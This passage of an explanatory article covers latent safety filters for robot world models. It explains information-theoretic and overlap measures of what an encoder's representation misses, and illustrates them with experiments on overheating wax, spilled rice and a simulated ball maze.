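To detect estimation gaps, they use mutual information, which measures how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about a safety label $Y$:

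$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label before the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy after it. Dividing $I(Y;X)$ by $H(Y)$ gives a score from 0, if the observation gives no information about the label, to 1, if it determines the label. Suppose that half of all situations are dangerous, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and that an image always moves the probability of danger to either 10 or 90 per cent. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the score is only 0.53, even though a guess based on the image would be right 90 per cent of the time.

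Nobody knows $H(Y \mid X)$ for real images. Kim and colleagues therefore train a simple linear classifier on the output of the image encoder and use its average logarithmic loss on new cases, $H(P,Q)$. This loss can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, which gives a lower bound:

$$I(Y;X) \ge H(Y) - H(P,Q)$$

A low score is therefore a warning, not proof, because the classifier may have missed information that is present, or the encoder may have discarded information that the image contained.

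### Wax on a hot plate

In the main test of estimation gaps, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate. The policy just held the pan still, so only the filter could prevent overheating, by lifting the pan. A colour camera can show that the wax has melted, but an infrared camera measures its heat directly.

The filter that used colour images alone failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. The filter that also received infrared images lifted it every time. The normalised information was 0.221 for colour images, 0.801 for infrared images and 0.853 for both together.

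Kim and colleagues labelled the wax as overheated whenever its average brightness in the infrared image passed a threshold, so an infrared image should determine the label completely and score 1. The method's estimate of 0.801 falls well short of that, perhaps because the researchers had only 40 runs and kept four of them for the final evaluation. The method may also underestimate the information in colour images, but the gap between the two cameras' scores is large and matches how the filters behaved.

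In one simulation, a small vehicle starts on a hot plate and must leave before it burns, but the colour camera shows the burn only after the vehicle has left. A filter trained on colour images kept the vehicle on the plate because, in its latents, staying never led to a visible failure, while leaving sometimes did. With infrared images as well, the filter accelerated the vehicle off the plate in time.

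In this simulation, a classifier that saw only the colour images labelled 86.4 per cent of situations correctly, but the information score was 0.182. The accuracy is high partly because most situations are safe.

### An extra sensor used only in training

Fitting every robot with an infrared camera may be expensive. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. The robot needed the infrared camera only to collect training data. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

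This result is consistent with the rule that no encoder can recover what the sensors missed. The new encoder's information score was still only 0.15, but the robot can learn that lifting the pan is the right backup action without knowing the temperature, because lifting lowers the risk of overheating whether the wax is warm or nearly too hot. As in Bleile's grid, a missing feature does not harm a decision that would be the same whatever the feature's value. The model's memory may also have helped, because the score covers single images while the world model combines several.

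The decision about when to lift does depend on the temperature. On a scale where overheating began at 0.75, the filter with an infrared camera intervened at an average brightness of 0.695, with a standard deviation of 0.073. The filter that used infrared images only during training intervened at an average of 0.522, with a standard deviation of 0.208. It prevented overheating by intervening earlier than necessary, and its timing was much less consistent.

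The same remedy would only partly work for an ambulance. A car that trained with a microphone and then drove without one might learn to pull over when it sees other vehicles do so. But the training wouldn't help if nothing in the camera image is related to the siren.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

The test of prediction gaps used a robot that tilted an opaque bottle, which was either empty or filled with rice. Spilled rice is easy to see on the table, so the colour images had an information score of 0.962. But the camera can't see into the bottle. A touch sensor on the gripper can help tell a full bottle from an empty one, although its score was only 0.221.

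The information score would therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong sensor here. It measures whether an observation reveals a failure that has already happened, but the robot needs to predict whether its next movement will cause one. Kim and colleagues check this separately by having the world model predict a short sequence of steps and comparing the predicted outcome with the real one.

Even that check can miss the problem when its results are averaged. The model that used only colour images had an F1 score of 0.988 for detecting safe outcomes, and the model that also used touch had a score of 0.991. The two models agreed on nearly everything, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times out of four. The robot tilted a filled bottle 50 times, and for many of the movements that caused a spill, the colour-only model predicted a lower probability of failure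 than the model with touch did.

As a remedy, the researchers made the filter more cautious without changing the model. They used conformal calibration, which sets an alarm threshold from held-out cases. They set the threshold from 50 spills to limit missed dangers to about 12 per cent, whereas FIPER used successful runs to limit false alarms. The colour-only filter then had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2 per cent or more, compared with 24 per cent for the model with touch.

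| Filter | Filled bottle, robot allowed to pour | Empty bottle, robot allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 14% | 18% |
| Colour images and touch | 14% | 60% |

Each percentage comes from 50 trials. Both filters let the robot spill rice about as often as the calibration allowed. But the colour-only filter allowed pouring from an empty bottle only four percentage points more often than from a full one, a difference that could easily be chance. It met its safety target by refusing most pours from either bottle. The guarantee does not cover how useful the robot remains.

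### Counting the needless alarms that a representation forces

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a way to measure a filter's conservatism from recorded cases, each labelled safe or dangerous by its outcome. The method doesn't need the true state of the world, which developers rarely have.

Two recorded cases almost never have exactly the same latent, because latents are lists of continuous numbers. The method therefore puts cases with similar latents and similar actions into groups. The overlap is the share of safe cases that are in a group with at least one dangerous case. If group $j$ has $a_j$ safe cases and $b_j$ dangerous ones, then

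$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

A filter that makes one decision for each group can avoid accepting any recorded danger only by refusing every group with $b_j \ge 1$, including the safe cases in those groups. It therefore refuses at least a share $D_0$ of the safe cases, and exactly that share if it refuses no other groups.

Suppose group A has 8 safe cases and 2 dangerous ones, group B has 10 safe cases and no dangerous ones, and group C has 2 safe cases and 3 dangerous ones. Of the 20 safe cases, 10 are in groups A and C, so the overlap is 50 per cent. The table shows what a filter can achieve.

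| Groups refused | Safe cases refused | Dangerous cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| C | 10% | 40% |
| A | 40% | 60% |
| A and C | 50% | 0% |

The last row uses the 2018 definition, under which a single unacceptable real situation makes the whole agent state a blind spot. A perfect predictor of these blind spots would flag A and C and miss no danger, but it would also raise an alarm in half of the safe cases. The overlap is therefore the false-alarm rate of even a perfect predictor under this definition. If a group has 999 white cars and one ambulance, the agent has to ask for help unnecessarily 999 times.

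Control theorists arrived at a similar definition independently. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, treat a latent as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. If $U$ is the set of unsafe states, the set of safe latents is

$$S_z = \{\, z : E(x) \ne z \text{ for every } x \in U \,\}$$

where $E$ maps states directly to latents. This suits a mathematical guarantee, which has to cover the worst case. But if every latent has one unsafe state somewhere behind it, the set is empty and the filter must refuse everything.

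A developer who finds that too cautious can accept some missed dangers, and the right number depends on how much worse an error is than a question. In the example, the chance of danger is 20 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group C. If an error is ten times as bad as a question, the agent should ask wherever the risk exceeds 10 per cent, so it should ask in both groups. If an error is only three times as bad, the agent should ask only in group C and accept the dangers in group A.

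Only a better representation can reduce both kinds of error. If a new feature split group A into its 8 safe and 2 dangerous cases, the overlap would fall from 50 to 10 per cent, and the filter would still catch every dangerous case.

The overlap depends on the size of the groups as well as on the encoder. If every case had its own group, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so the measure is useful only for comparing encoders with groups of the same size. It is also sensitive to wrong labels. If a supervisor makes one unnecessary correction in a group of 500 safe cases, that case counts as dangerous and the other 499 count towards the overlap.

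### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in simulated mazes where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. Each maze contained a randomly placed block that was visible in the camera images but not registered by the sensors for the ball's position and speed. Each action was five pushes, and it was dangerous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. About 17 per cent of the recorded actions were dangerous.

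All three encoders received the same images and sensor readings. The planner's encoder came from a world model trained without safety labels, and the joint encoder came from the same kind of world model trained to predict those labels as well. The safety encoder was a separate network trained only on the labels and not used by the planner. The researchers sorted the latents into 100 groups and the actions into nine to calculate the overlap. For the filters, they trained the same small classifier on each encoder's latents and used conformal calibration to limit accepted dangers to 2 per cent.

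| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Accepted share of dangers caused by the block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Joint | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Safety | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The classifiers refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest, because they could make different decisions within a group and could allow a few dangerous actions. Still, the encoder with the lowest overlap also had the filter that refused the fewest safe actions.

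The clearest evidence that the planner's encoder had discarded the block comes from 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball, speed and action, but the block was in a different place, which made the action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The planner's encoder produced almost identical latents for the two scenes. Its filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it made one error in every pair, with 484 false alarms and 116 missed dangers. Another threshold would change the split but not the total of 600. The safety encoder's filter was right about both scenes in 86 per cent of pairs, and the joint encoder's filter in 10 per cent.

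The block was in the images all along, so the information was lost in the encoder rather than the sensors. The world model was trained with the action reconstruction that Toso and colleagues recommend, but the guarantee that comes with it doesn't cover the block, because the ball's pushes can't move the block.

The joint encoder's weak result is less conclusive. Mootz and colleagues trained it only once and gave the safety labels a single fixed weight, and a larger weight might have preserved the block. The safety encoder also had a different architecture, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

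The refusal rates depend on more than what an encoder keeps. The same classifier refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions when it received the full state, including the position of the block, but 16.1 per cent with the safety encoder. The form of the information evidently also affects how well a small classifier can use it.

The effect of the encoder choice depends on how many dangers the filter is allowed to accept. The next table gives the share of safe actions refused at different limits.

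| Limit on accepted dangers | Planner's encoder | Joint encoder | Safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

With a loose limit, the three filters are about equally good, because they can accept the dangerous actions that are hard to recognise. With a strict limit, the planner's encoder makes the filter refuse two thirds of all safe actions. Hidden information therefore matters most where errors are serious and developers can tolerate few of them.

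Meeting the limit can give false comfort, because conformal calibration limits only the average over all dangers. An alarm can meet its target while most of its misses fall in a single blind spot. All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of dangers overall, as intended, but the filter on the planner's encoder accepted 15.3 per cent of those that the block caused. The overall rate stayed low because most dangers in the maze came from the walls. A developer can measure the misses separately for a cause they suspect, but not for one that nobody has thought of.

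Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 37 per cent of all runs ended against a wall and 11 per cent against the block. With the safety encoder's filter, it reached just as many goals, and wall and block collisions fell to 6 and 1 per cent. The other two filters prevented slightly more wall collisions, but they stopped the ball before it reached most of the goals. The comparison was not quite even, because in this test the safety encoder used a classifier trained together with it, while the others kept the shared one.

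The safety encoder kept information about the block because its training labels included collisions with the block. Labels from a maze without blocks would not have trained it to do so. Likewise, failures from a simulator without ambulances would not train an encoder to keep information about flashing lights, even if every camera image on the road showed them. The encoder would first need real-world labels from someone who can see the ambulance.
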